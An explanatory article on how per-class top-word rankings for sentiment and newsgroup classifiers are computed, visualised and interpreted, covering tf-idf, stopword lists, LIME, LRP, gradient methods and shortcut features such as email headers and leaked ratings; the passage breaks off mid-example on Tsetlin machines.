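# Top Class-Specific Words in Sentiment and Document Classifiers: How They Are Ranked, Drawn and Read

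## What a per-class word ranking is and how it is drawn

Text classification automatically sorts texts into categories chosen in advance. A program learns from labeled examples and then labels new texts. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *The Text Classification Pipeline*, count sentiment analysis, topic classification, news classification and author profiling among its common forms. Sentiment analysis sorts texts by the opinion they express. Its simplest version has two classes, positive and negative, and the texts are often film or product reviews.

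A per-class word ranking summarises a text classifier, or the texts behind it, by listing the words that count most strongly towards each class. A ranking for negative film reviews might begin with "awful" and "boring", and one for newsgroup posts about space with "orbit". Researchers use these lists to check what a classifier has picked up and to get a first impression of a collection too large to read. The lists look reassuring because a person doing the same job would rely on much the same words. A ranking depends on the trained model, the formula that orders the words and the cleaning done before training, as well as on the texts. A single model can produce a list headed by "superb" or one headed by "the".

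### Counting words and adding up weights

Traditional classifiers work on numbers, so text must first be converted into them. The simplest method is the bag of words, which splits each text into words, counts how often each one occurs, and ignores their order. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* guide, part of the documentation of a widely used Python library for machine learning, gives an example of what this loses. "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?" contain the same words, so they receive identical counts, which don't show that one is a question. Each word in the vocabulary is a feature, meaning an input that the classifier can use. Pairs of neighbouring words can also be features, as can punctuation marks if the software keeps them. The guide describes a collection of 10,000 short texts with a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, from which a top-twenty list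 would show one word in 5,000. Each text uses 100 to 1,000 of those words.

Many systems then reweight the counts by tf-idf, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, which shrinks the words that turn up everywhere. Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, use the textbook version:

idf(word) = log(number of texts ÷ number of texts that contain the word)

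They multiply this by the word's count in the text, adjusted for length. A word that occurs in every text gets log 1, which is 0, so it drops out. scikit-learn adds 1 to the logarithm, so the same word keeps an idf of 1. Two systems that both use tf-idf can therefore differ on whether "the" reaches the classifier. In the library's worked example, six tiny documents all contain one word, and two of them also contain a rarer one. The first document has the common word three times and the rarer word once. Under the default settings, the common word gets the larger value in that document, 0.85 against 0.52.

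A linear classifier turns these values into one score per class:

score(class) = bias(class) + sum over all words of [weight(class, word) × value(word)]

The value is the word's count or tf-idf in the text. The weight is a number set during training, positive if the word counts towards the class and negative if it counts against it. The bias is the class's starting score, before any words are added. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), two standard classifiers, set their weights by different rules but calculate scores in the same way.

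Because the score is a sum, it can be split into the contributions of individual words. If a review contains "dreadful" twice, and the weight of "dreadful" for the negative class is 1.5, the word contributes 3.0 to that review's negative score. All the contributions plus the bias equal the score exactly. Neural network scores do not split this simply, so researchers estimate each word's share with attribution methods. Explaining one prediction in this way gives a local explanation, while a global explanation describes the model's general behaviour. *Class Explanations* (Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023) treats the summary of a whole class as one kind of global explanation. Local explanations from thousands of reviews can be combined into a single list for the class in more than one reasonable way.

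Much of the interest in these lists is in which kinds of word rank highest. Content words, typically nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, have a meaning of their own outside the sentence. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "we", mainly mark grammatical relations. Stopwords are words that somebody has judged uninformative and listed for removal, and most are function words. Saynova and colleagues note that what counts as a stopword can depend on the subject. In parliamentary debates, the title of the chamber's speaker is a noun with its own meaning, but it is so much a part of procedure that it can act as a stopword. They also point out that function words make awkward explanations, because a classifier can exploit a small, steady difference in how often two groups use "also" that a human reader can do very little with.

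### Frequency, weights and distinctiveness

Horn and colleagues set out three ways to score words for a class and tried them on 10,000 paragraphs from scientific papers about ten types of cancer.

The simplest method ranks words by frequency within the class, adding up each word's tf-idf values over all the class's texts. This needs no classifier. It finds words that are common in the class without being in nearly every text of the collection, but it doesn't compare classes. For lung cancer, "patients" came out as a relevant word, but papers on other cancers discuss patients too, so the word doesn't help distinguish lung cancer from them.

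A trained classifier supplies the missing comparison, since training gives large weights to words that help to separate the classes. Horn and colleagues advise against ranking words by weight alone, because a word with a very large weight may identify the class beyond doubt but occur in only a handful of texts. Instead, they multiply the weight by the word's tf-idf value in each text of the class and add up the results, which amounts to summing the local explanations of all the texts in the class. Each word also gets an equal share of the bias, which doesn't change the ranking. "Patients" still ranked comparatively high for lung cancer, because its tf-idf values were so large that a small positive weight was enough. Scores can also be negative, as for "breast cancer", which counted against the lung cancer class. The method makes sense only if the classifier is fairly accurate, and their SVM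 named the right cancer type 95% of the time.

Distinctiveness compares the classes directly, again without a classifier. For each word, take the share of texts in the target class that contain it. Then take the same share in each of the other classes, average those shares and add their standard deviation, which gives a background rate. The score is the mean of two parts:

- the difference between the target rate and the background rate, or 0 if the difference is negative;
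- the ratio of the two rates, rescaled so that a ratio of 1 or less gives 0 and a ratio of 4 or more gives 1.

Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. The difference alone would give a low score to a news event mentioned in a modest number of today's articles and hardly any of yesterday's. When the background rate is 5%, the ratio alone gives the same maximum score to a word in 30% of the target texts and a word in all of them. Averaging the two parts gives those words scores of 0.625 and 0.975.

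A distinctive word can still be meaningless. In *New York Times* snippets, "Tuesday" spikes on Tuesdays, and Horn and colleagues warn that a comparison of two periods may select it as distinctive only because one period has more Tuesdays.

For exploring a collection, they preferred distinctiveness, which is fast and works even for groups with few texts. They recommended the weights multiplied by the feature values for understanding a classifier. I think this division is more than a matter of preference, because summed tf-idf and distinctiveness don't depend on a trained model.

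Log-odds scores, which also compare word frequencies between groups, do not depend on a classifier either. Of the rankings described here, only those that include a model's weights are evidence about what that model computes.

### One model, three rankings

Even a formula that includes the weights leaves some choices open. The example here uses three words from an invented film-review classifier that works on raw counts.

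| Word | Weight for positive | Mean count, all reviews | Mean count, positive reviews | Weight × overall mean | Weight × positive excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.05 | 12.0 | 12.2 | **0.60** | 0.010 |
| good | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | **0.080** |
| superb | **2.0** | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.016 |

A word's positive excess is its mean count in positive reviews minus its mean count in all reviews. It is 0.2 for "the", 0.1 for "good" and 0.008 for "superb". Ranking by weight puts "superb" first, ranking by weight times mean count in all reviews puts "the" first, and ranking by weight times positive excess puts "good" first. The choice of ranking doesn't change the model or the score it gives each review.

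A word's weight is the change in the score from one more occurrence of that word. One "superb" moves a review's score as far as forty extra uses of "the", but at least 99 in 100 reviews do not contain "superb", so this comparison is not very informative about a typical review. Weights also depend on units. If "superb" is counted in tens instead of ones, its weight has to rise from 2 to 20 to keep the predictions unchanged. For the same reason, a weight trained on tf-idf values is not directly comparable with one trained on counts.

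Multiplying by the overall mean solves both problems but creates another. "The" adds 0.60 to the average review, more than "good" does, but it works much like a second bias because it adds nearly the same amount to both classes. If the classes are the same size, negative reviews average 11.8 occurrences, so the word adds 0.61 to the average positive review and 0.59 to the average negative one. The summed classifier scores of Horn and colleagues would have the same problem on raw counts, with "the" at 0.61 per positive review and "good" at 0.48. The tf-idf step matters a good deal here because a textbook idf of zero removes "the" before the formula is applied.

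The excess removes the part that all reviews share. Weight times excess, summed over the vocabulary, equals the gap between the average positive review's score and the average review's score, so each word's figure is its share of that gap. This is probably the most useful of the three for explaining why positive reviews score as positive. However, the figures depend on which reviews go into the averages, so a different collection could reorder the list without any change to the model.

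### What can appear on the list at all

None of these formulas can rank a word that preprocessing has already removed. By default, scikit-learn treats punctuation as a separator and keeps only words of at least two letters. Commas, exclamation marks, "I" and "a" cannot appear in a ranking made with these defaults, so their absence is not evidence that they were useless for the task. By contrast, Siino and colleagues describe one team that replaced "!!!" with a dedicated label, as a possible sign of sentiment, and another that kept "up" and "up!" as separate dictionary entries.

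Frequency cut-offs remove rare words. Saynova and colleagues leave out words that occur in two or fewer texts because these may not be useful for generalising. In a collection of 200 reviews, the invented "superb" would occur about twice, so this rule would remove it from the list even though it has the largest weight.

Stop lists mainly remove common words, but they vary widely. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 English lists, which ranged from 24 to 988 words. Of the 2,066 different words on these lists, 807 (39.1%) were on only one list, and 64 were on more than 80% of the lists. The scikit-learn list was copied from an information retrieval group in Glasgow, and the library's maintainers did not know how it was compiled. It included "computer" until 2011 and still had "system" and "cry" in 2018. It had "very" but not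 "really", and "get" but not "make". If a ranking for posts about computer hardware lacks "system", the stop list may have removed it.

The stop list also has to match how the software splits words. For example, scikit-learn splits "we've" into "we" and "ve". If the stop list contains "we've" but not "ve", then "ve" stays in the data and may appear in a ranking, where readers can mistake it for a finding.

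It is doubtful that removing stop words makes classifiers more accurate. Siino and colleagues found it to be the most common preprocessing step in the literature and report that it often helps. They also describe a 2014 comparison on six Twitter datasets in which ready-made lists hurt sentiment classification. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) tested the lists from scikit-learn (318 words) and two language toolkits, NLTK (198) and spaCy (326), on two tasks that involved classifying court opinions. In all twelve tests the classifier did worse than with no removal, although the paper does not conclude that such lists harm the classification of court opinions. The length of a list did not predict the damage, which depended on which words were removed and which common phrases their removal broke up. A list built for these tasks by testing every candidate word one at a time brought no detectable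 improvement.

For sentiment, the most worrying stop word is "not", which Nothman and colleagues found on most lists. Removing it turns "not good" into "good", so a complaint raises the count of a positive word. Using word pairs as features does not help if stop words are removed first, because the pair "not good" can no longer form. Removal also affects negations unevenly. Several toolkits split "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", but only one of the 52 lists included "n't", so with most lists "does not work" loses its negation while "doesn't work" keeps it.

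*Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey, describes the usual convention for negation, in which a negator affects the words that follow it, up to the next punctuation mark or the end of the sentence. *Fast and accurate sentiment classification using an enhanced Naive Bayes model* (2013) builds this into the features by turning every word after "not" or "n't" into a new word, such as "not_good", until the next punctuation mark. Since negated forms are scarce, the method also adds one "not_good" to the negative class each time "good" occurs in a positive review, which raised accuracy by about 1%. A ranking from this system can show "not_good" as its own entry, but some of the evidence for that entry is artificial because it comes from positive reviews that used "good".

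The order of the steps also matters. If punctuation is removed before negation is marked, the marking continues to the end of the text, and if "not" is removed first, the marking never starts. Turkish adds a further difficulty because a suffix can carry the negation, and a stop list of whole words does not affect suffixes. *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) marks the roots of negated words with an underscore and keeps words that help to identify opinions when removing stopwords.

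### Tables, bars, clouds and scatter plots

A table gives the exact scores, but the reader has to compare them. A bar chart shows each score as a length, and bars on the opposite side of zero can show words that count against a class. A word cloud packs the words together, usually in no particular order, and shows each word's score by its font size.

A two-class scatter plot gives each word a point, with its rate in one class on the horizontal axis and its rate in the other on the vertical. "The" would sit far from the origin and almost on the diagonal, since both rates are high and similar. "Superb" would sit near the origin, and words that are common in one class and rare in the other would sit towards the top-left or bottom-right corner. Horn and colleagues plot their distinctiveness score over the same two rates. A scatter plot shows frequency and distinctiveness separately, whereas a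 ranking has to combine them into one number. However, the plot gets crowded near the origin because so many words are rare in both classes.

In *Taking Word Clouds Apart*, Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017) measured how well people read lists of scored words. They varied the layout (rows, columns or scattered, as in a typical word cloud) and how the score was shown (font size, colour intensity, bars or circles). In their first experiment, 60 people recruited online did 48 trials each. Every display had 24 words, two of them marked. Participants picked the marked word with the smaller value and estimated the proportion between the two values. Bars and circles led to smaller errors than font size and colour, with some overlap between the results. Bars in columns did best, and scattered layouts did worse than columns.

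The advantage reversed when another 60 people had to find a given word among 50. They were about 1.2 seconds faster with font size and colour than with bars and circles, mostly because of words with large or medium scores. The differences faded on harder tasks. When 150 participants had ten seconds to match a display to one of four medical specialities, they did about equally well with every way of showing the score. Another 150 looked for 30 seconds at words about patients' complaints and then wrote down the problems they had noticed. Those who saw the words without scores did as well as the others, but participants reported a topic more often when its words had large scores.

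A word cloud conveys the gist of a class fairly well, but it is a poor way to show that one word outscores another three to one. Since claims about top words are usually about order and margin, bars in columns seem the better default. Felix and colleagues suggest the same design as a compromise between finding words and comparing values.

Grouping related words helps when the aim is to convey the gist. In *An Evaluation of Semantically Grouped Word Cloud Designs*, Hearst, Pedersen and colleagues (2020) showed people 25 words at a time, five clues for each of five unnamed categories. "Menu", "waiter" and "tablecloth", for example, pointed to "restaurant". People guessed the categories better when white space or colour separated the groups than when they saw a standard cloud. The researchers grouped the words by hand and kept the categories distinct, so automatic grouping may help less. They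 also cite a survey of 4,306 users of Wordle, a popular word-cloud tool, roughly half of whom did not understand what font size meant. Most of those users had entered text they had written or already knew well, while readers of a classifier's top words seldom know the text that well.

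## Newsgroup posts: topic words and email headers

The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains posts from Usenet, a network of public discussion groups older than the web. A classifier has to work out which group each post came from. According to Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, Ken Lang originally collected the posts, probably for a paper on filtering Usenet news. UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) lists 20,000 messages from twenty groups. The version in scikit-learn's *Real world datasets* has 18,846 posts, with 11,314 earlier ones for training and 7,532 later ones for testing. The groups include sci.space, sci.med (medicine), comp.graphics and alt.atheism.

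A raw newsgroup post opens with header lines that give the sender, the subject and often the sender's organisation. Many posts also quote an earlier message, along with its writer's name and address, and some end with a signature. Regular contributors tend to stay in the same groups, so a classifier can use these details to identify a post's newsgroup.

### Top words before and after cleaning

scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* trains a linear classifier on 2,034 posts from four groups. It removes stopwords, applies tf-idf and ranks words by their weight times their mean value over all training posts. These are the top five words for each group, first from full posts and then after an automatic filter has stripped headers, signatures and quotations:

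| Newsgroup | Full posts | Stripped posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| alt.atheism | keith, god, atheists, people, caltech | don, people, say, religion, post |
| comp.graphics | graphics, university, thanks, does, image | graphics, file, thanks, image, does |
| sci.space | space, nasa, orbit, moon, access | space, like, nasa, orbit, launch |
| talk.religion.misc | christian, com, god, morality, people | god, christian, jesus, christians, wrong |

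"Space" and "orbit" name the topic and remain after cleaning. "Caltech" has nothing to do with atheism. The example explains it with a post about morality that quotes a contributor named Keith with a caltech.edu address, so one person probably accounts for much of the weight of two top-five words. "University" and "access" seem less suspicious, but they also drop out after stripping and may well have come from headers and addresses. The cleaned lists still contain uninformative words. "Don" is probably what remains of "don't" after the library splits it, and "like" has little to do with space.

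eli5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for a library that displays classifiers' weights, shows the same mixture without a stop list or tf-idf. It trains logistic regression on raw word counts from four groups and ranks words by weight alone. For medicine, "pitt" (2.02) outranks "doctor" (1.95) and "disease" (1.70). "Mathew" and "keith" come ahead of "atheism" in the atheism list, and "rutgers" comes ahead of "church" in the list for soc.religion.christian. The words that count most against the Christianity group are "host", "nntp" and "posting", which all occur in a single header line, NNTP-Posting-Host. The graphics list is the exception, with "graphics", "images" and "files" near the top and no obvious names.

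The names also turn up in a ranking that uses no classifier. Ferreira, de Medeiros and de Franca (2018), in *DCDistance*, removed stopwords, reduced words to their stems and added up each word's tf-idf values within a group. Their top ten for sci.space includes "space", "orbit", "mission" and "planet", but also "henri", the stem of "Henry". The atheism list includes "livesei", from the surname Livesey. These names are therefore unusually frequent in the posts themselves, so a different classifier could also rely on them.

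A ranking can also hide words from email headers. An older scikit-learn documentation page, *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, trains a naive Bayes classifier, which uses how often each word occurs in each class. Its list for the space class begins with "space", "edu", "nasa" and "henry". The current guide has the same code and test score, but its list begins with "the", "of", "to" and "space". Neither page explains the change. A naive Bayes weight is the logarithm of a word's estimated share of the class's text, so very common words should come first unless they have been removed. The older list probably comes from a run that used a stop list to remove them. The current guide still warns that the classifier has picked up names and email addresses, although "edu" is the only visible trace of them in its lists.

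### Lower scores on a fairer test

The naive Bayes classifier scores a macro F1 of 0.882 on full posts. For each class, F1 combines the share of its posts that the classifier finds with how often the classifier is right when it predicts that class, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. Stripping headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts alone lowers the score to 0.773, and stripping them from the training posts as well gives 0.770. Retraining on stripped posts did not raise the score, which suggests that the classifier trained on full posts had already learned about as much from the topic words as the retrained one.

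Splitting the posts by date didn't expose the problem, probably because many of the same people were still posting after the cut-off. The scikit-learn documentation warns that high scores on the full posts would not carry over to texts from another period, and recommends removing the metadata before any evaluation.

eli5 removes headers and signatures but leaves quotations in place, and its accuracy falls from 0.891 to 0.852. The tutorial treats this as an improvement, since the classifier probably does better on unseen messages and only the test has become harder. The email fragments disappear from the example post it inspects, but ordinary words such as "do" and "my" now get high weights. A stop list brings accuracy back up to 0.871, and tf-idf without a stop list brings it to 0.892. The last figure is practically the same as the accuracy of the original classifier, which had the addresses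 to help it. Someone who saw only the two accuracies would have no reason to prefer either model.

### How LIME explains a single prediction

Both tutorials could read weights straight from a linear model. For other classifiers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. For a single post, it works as follows:

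1. Make thousands of copies of the post and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D² ÷ σ²). D is the cosine distance between the two texts, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Pick a small number of words and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which of those words are present.

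The linear model's weights are the explanation. Fitting them means making this sum as small as possible:

sum over all copies of [closeness weight × (classifier's probability − linear model's prediction)²]

Suppose a post has 100 different words, each used once, and σ is 0.25. A copy that keeps 81 of the words is at distance 0.1 and gets a weight of 0.85. A copy that keeps 25 is at distance 0.5 and gets a weight of 0.02, so it hardly affects the fit. The presence of a word with a large positive weight raises the probability of the class in texts close to this post, but may not in other posts.

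To check that LIME finds the right words, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews, limiting each classifier to at most ten features per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features the classifiers used.

eli5's *TextExplainer* applies LIME to a post about kidney stones. The classifier compresses the tf-idf values into 100 numbers before making its decision, so it has no weights for individual words. It gives the medicine group a probability of 0.995. Deleting six of the words that LIME highlights, among them "kidney", "stones" and "pain", cuts this to 0.376, just below the figure for Christianity. The list of six also includes "recall" and "tech", which are less obviously medical. On fresh altered copies, the linear model chose the same group as the classifier about 99% of the time, with closer copies counting for more.

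That agreement rate is a useful check, but it can miss a bad explanation. The tutorial also builds an artificial classifier that labels a text "medicine" if it has an odd number of characters or contains "medication". LIME found the word but missed the rule about length, and agreement dropped to 79%. In another trial, the classifier used fragments of four or five characters rather than whole words. Agreement was 92% and the highlighted words looked plausible, but LIME had deleted only whole words, so its copies of the text could not show that the classifier used fragments. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainty.

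### Atheism against Christianity

The best-known use of LIME on this dataset explains a classifier that separates atheism posts from Christianity posts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a non-linear SVM on single words, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. The explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were atheism posts. If the two classes were equally large, the word would occur in about 44% of atheism posts and fewer than 1% of Christianity posts. It was therefore a strong predictor of the class, although it had nothing to do with religion. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters.

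To measure how much the suspect words hurt the classifier, the researchers collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They also trained a second classifier on posts from which they had removed many of these words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

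The original classifier did little better than guessing on the web pages, although anyone choosing by test score would have picked it. The cleaned classifier still scored almost 20 points lower on the web pages than on the newsgroup test posts. Some of that drop may come from remaining shortcuts, and some from differences in language between web pages and newsgroup posts.

People did notice the fault when they saw the explanations. Crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with up to six words for each of six posts. They then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and post selection method had 100 participants. Participants were good at choosing the cleaned classifier under every method, and they did better with LIME than with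 a simpler method that removed the most influential words one by one. Their task was easier than usual because someone reading a single list has no cleaned classifier to compare it with.

In a second experiment, ten workers saw explanations from the faulty classifier alone and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier without the words each worker had marked, then repeated the process with new workers for two more rounds, producing 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the workers did not know about them. When LIME's explanations came from posts selected to cover many important words, each chain of three workers removed about 200 words in under 11 minutes. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of those words.

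### Tracing a score back through a network

Unlike LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the classifier's calculation and divides the score for a class among the words of the text. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied LRP to all twenty newsgroups, using a small neural network and a linear SVM. They removed headers but kept stopwords, signatures and quotations. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 80.19% for the network and 80.10% for the SVM.

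The network replaces each word with 300 numbers, learned beforehand from other texts, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. It then applies 800 filters to every pair of neighbouring words, keeps each filter's highest value in the post, and combines those values into a score for each group. LRP starts from the score for one group and hands it down layer by layer:

relevance passed from k to j = relevance of k × [contribution of j to k ÷ sum of all contributions to k]

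Here k is a unit in the network and j is one of the units that feed into it. The contribution of j is its value times the weight of the connection, plus an equal share of k's bias and a tiny term that prevents division by zero. If k has a relevance of 3 and its three inputs contributed 8, 4 and −2, they receive 2.4, 1.2 and −0.6, which add up to 3. Where the network kept only a filter's highest value, the word pair that produced it receives all of that filter's relevance. A word's score is the sum of the relevance of its 300 numbers. For the SVM, the rule reduces to the weight-times-value scores of Horn and colleagues.

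*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a sci.med post in which "sickness" and "discomfort" supported the medical label, while "astronaut" and "Shuttle" had negative scores.

To list the top words for a newsgroup, Arras and colleagues calculated each word's relevance to that group in every test post, including posts from other groups. They sorted the words by relevance and kept the top thirty. They don't describe summing or averaging a word's relevance across posts, so a very high score in one post can be enough to put a word on the list.

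The network's list for space begins with "spacecraft", "orbit", "NASA" and "Mars", and the one for medicine with "symptoms" and "treatments". Some of the network's top words never occur in the training posts, but they score highly because their word vectors resemble those of words that do. The SVM can't score words that are absent from the training posts. Its space list contains "pat" in 7th place, "henry" in 13th and "nicho" in 20th. About 79% of the 201 training occurrences of "henry" were in sci.space, and "nicho" appeared in nine sci.space posts and nowhere else. The SVM's medicine list has "she" in 20th place because of one test post that contains it 18 times.

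Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is better suited to finding relevant words. The lists seem to support this, but part of the advantage may come from how the network processes its input. Words missing from the pretrained vocabulary are entered as zeros, so rare names and fragments of addresses may have had little chance of scoring. The network also keeps only each filter's highest value, which concentrates relevance on a few words.

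Their deletion test gives better evidence that the network uses its top words. They deleted up to 50 words from each test post of at least 100 words. When they started with posts the network had classified correctly and removed the most relevant words first, accuracy fell faster than when they removed words at random or by sensitivity analysis, which scores words by how steeply the output changes with them. They did not run this test on the SVM. To compare the two models, they weighted each post's words by each model's relevance scores and measured how well another simple classifier could then identify the group. The network reached 0.808 and the SVM 0.798, a much smaller gap than the word lists suggest.

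### Content words can be shortcuts too

"Keith" and "caltech" reached the top five in the scikit-learn example even though it used a stop list. Stop lists do not remove such names, or nouns such as "host" and "university", because they are content words. These words are also shortcuts, since they predict the newsgroup without having any stable link to its subject. A list without stopwords may therefore be just as unsound as one full of them. The eli5 example shows that stopwords and shortcuts are separate problems, because removing the headers got rid of the email fragments but left "do" and "my" with high weights.

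Whether a word is a shortcut also depends on what the classifier is used for. "Henry" is decent evidence for sorting next week's posts into the same newsgroups, because regular contributors will probably keep writing about the same things, but it is useless for recognising a newspaper article about space.

Some shortcuts are hard to spot by eye. The crowd workers judged words by their meaning, so they could easily reject "Posting" but would have had little reason to reject a word that fitted the topic. "Nasa" fits the topic and stays in the top five after cleaning. It is also part of the email addresses of people who work at the agency, and "gov" appears alongside it in the older scikit-learn list. The rankings don't show how much of the word's weight on the full posts came from discussions of the agency and how much from those addresses.

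## Movie reviews: which words rank highest for praise and for criticism

Unlike newsgroups about space and medicine, which each have their own nouns, favorable and unfavorable film reviews share a subject and differ in the writer's opinion. In *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) asked two people to name the words that reveal this opinion, a task that seems easy.

### Word lists from people and from counts

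The two people were computer science graduate students who worked separately. Pang and colleagues turned each student's list into a simple program that counts the positive and negative words in a review and picks whichever class has more words. They also made their own list after a quick look at word frequencies. The test set held 700 positive and 700 negative reviews from a Usenet group, so guessing would get half of them right. The labels came from the reviewers' own star or number ratings.

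| Source of the list | Positive words | Negative words | Accuracy | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student 1 | dazzling, brilliant, phenomenal, excellent, fantastic | suck, terrible, awful, unwatchable, hideous | 58% | 75% |
| Student 2 | eleven words, among them gripping, cool and exciting | bad, cliched, sucks, boring, stupid, slow | 64% | 39% |
| Word frequencies | love, wonderful, best, great, superb, still, beautiful | bad, worst, stupid, waste, boring, ?, ! | 69% | 16% |

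Most ties were reviews that contained none of the listed words. If half of the tied reviews were classified correctly, the first student's list was right on about 82% of the rest, against about 73% for each of the other two lists. These are upper estimates, because the researchers broke ties in whichever way gave the best accuracy. The first student's words were therefore good evidence but seldom appeared. The third list had the highest overall accuracy because its words, though weaker evidence, covered more reviews.

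People would be unlikely to think of "?" or "still" as sentiment words, but Pang and colleagues could explain both afterwards. Reviewers who dislike a film ask questions such as "What was the director thinking?", and "still" often introduces a favourable verdict after some complaints, as in "Still, though, it was worth seeing". They don't explain "!", which seems to be on the list only because of its counts. The third list also had an unfair advantage because its word frequencies came partly from the test reviews.

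Trained classifiers did better than any of the lists. Pang and colleagues removed the ratings from the text, kept punctuation marks as separate features and used no stop list. A linear SVM reached 82.9% accuracy when it recorded only whether each word was present, but 72.8% with word counts. They suggest that writers convey a topic by repeating its main words, but that this may be less true of an opinion. The students had chosen almost only adjectives, so the researchers also trained an SVM on the 2,633 adjectives in the data. It reached 75.1%, compared with 81.4% for an SVM trained on the 2,633 most frequent words of any kind. Those frequent words must include many function words, although the test doesn't show how much the function words contributed.

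Word lists of every kind fail on some reviews. Pang and colleagues often found reviewers who described everything that should have made a film brilliant and then wrote that it failed. Such a review contains more praise than criticism, so a classifier that adds up words will probably label it positive.

### Averaged gradients and a nearly linear network

*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) released a larger dataset of reviews from the film website IMDb, which many later studies use. It has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive, with at most 30 reviews of any film. According to the documentation on Hugging Face, no film appears in both parts, so memorising names from particular films should help little on the test. Maas and colleagues did not apply a standard stop list, because words such as "not" signal sentiment,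 and they kept "!" and ":-)" for the same reason. A plain bag-of-words classifier scored 87.80% on the test reviews.

Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, trained a neural network with two hidden layers on these reviews. Its inputs were 1 for each word present and 0 for each word absent, and its accuracy was 85.4%. A network of this kind has no single weight for a word, so Hechtlinger used the input gradient, which is the slope of the output as one input changes:

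average slope(word) = sum over test reviews of [∂output ÷ ∂word] ÷ number of test reviews

In a linear classifier the slope is the same in every review and equals the word's weight. In a network it can vary, because "excellent" might make a large difference to a mixed review and very little to one that is already full of praise. These words had the largest averages:

| Class | Top five words, with average slopes |
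| --- | --- |
| Positive | excellent (0.096), great (0.091), perfect (0.085), amazing (0.082), wonderful (0.080) |
| Negative | worst (−0.160), waste (−0.117), boring (−0.105), awful (−0.103), bad (−0.097) |

Hechtlinger then built a simpler rule that uses only the averages, without the network. It adds up the average slopes of all the words in a review and classifies the review as positive if the total is above zero. "Excellent" and "worst" together contribute −0.064, for example, so a review containing both is classified as positive only if its other words total more than 0.064. The rule gave the same classification as the network on 24,907 of the 25,000 test reviews, or 99.6%.

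This is much stronger evidence than a sensible-looking list of the top five words. It shows that the network had learned something very close to a linear classifier, and that the full set of averages accurately summarizes its decisions, including its mistakes. In a nearly linear network, the slope at 0 or 1 is also almost the same as the effect of adding the whole word. The two can differ in other networks, because a word is either present or absent and the slope only measures the effect of a very small change.

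The same approach gave less clear results on a second network, which read three neighbouring words at a time and reached 89.2%. Hechtlinger represented each word by 50 numbers and ranked the words of a single review by the length of their gradients. This length measures how strongly a word can affect the output, but not in which direction. In the phrase "ape was outstanding", the top word was "ape", probably because of the two words after it. "Unconvincing" ranked third in a favourable review.

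### Ratings left in the text

Pang and colleagues removed the ratings from their reviews, but many IMDb reviews still contain them. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) found this using BERT, a pretrained neural language model that reached 93% on the dataset. They took 2,500 test reviews that the model had classified as negative, scored each word by the length of its gradient and grouped reviews with similar top words into five clusters.

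The largest cluster, with 71% of the reviews, had "terrible", "horrible", "boring", "recommend" and "dull" as its top words. "Recommend" probably comes from phrases such as "can't recommend". Another cluster, with 5% of the reviews, had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These reviews contained expressions such as "3 out of 10", which reveal the label because the labels come from the ratings. At least 12% of all IMDb reviews contain such a rating.

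A single list for the negative class could easily have left out numbers such as "3", since they dominate in so few reviews. Comparing word frequencies between the classes did not reveal them either, because "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews and stands out only after a model has learned what it means next to "/ 10".

### How a Tsetlin machine votes

A Tsetlin machine learns logical rules instead of a weight for each word. In *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026) trained two versions on the IMDb reviews. Their comparison shows how much the training method alone can change a word ranking.

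Each rule, called a clause, is a set of conditions joined by "and". Each condition requires a word or word pair to be either present or absent. For every possible condition, the clause has a small automaton that switches the condition on or off. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) describes the automaton as a row of states, half of which mean "include" and half "exclude". Rewards and penalties during training move the automaton from one state to another.

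A clause votes only when all its conditions hold. It has a weight for each class, which can be positive or negative:

class sum = sum of the weights, for that class, of all the clauses that match the review

The class with the highest sum wins. The IMDb models had 10,000 clauses, far too many to read, so the researchers pooled them into one score per word. Suppose that a model has only these three clauses, with these weights for the positive class:

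- "wonderful" present and "waste" absent: 3
- "wonderful" present and "ending" present: 2
- "waste" present: −4

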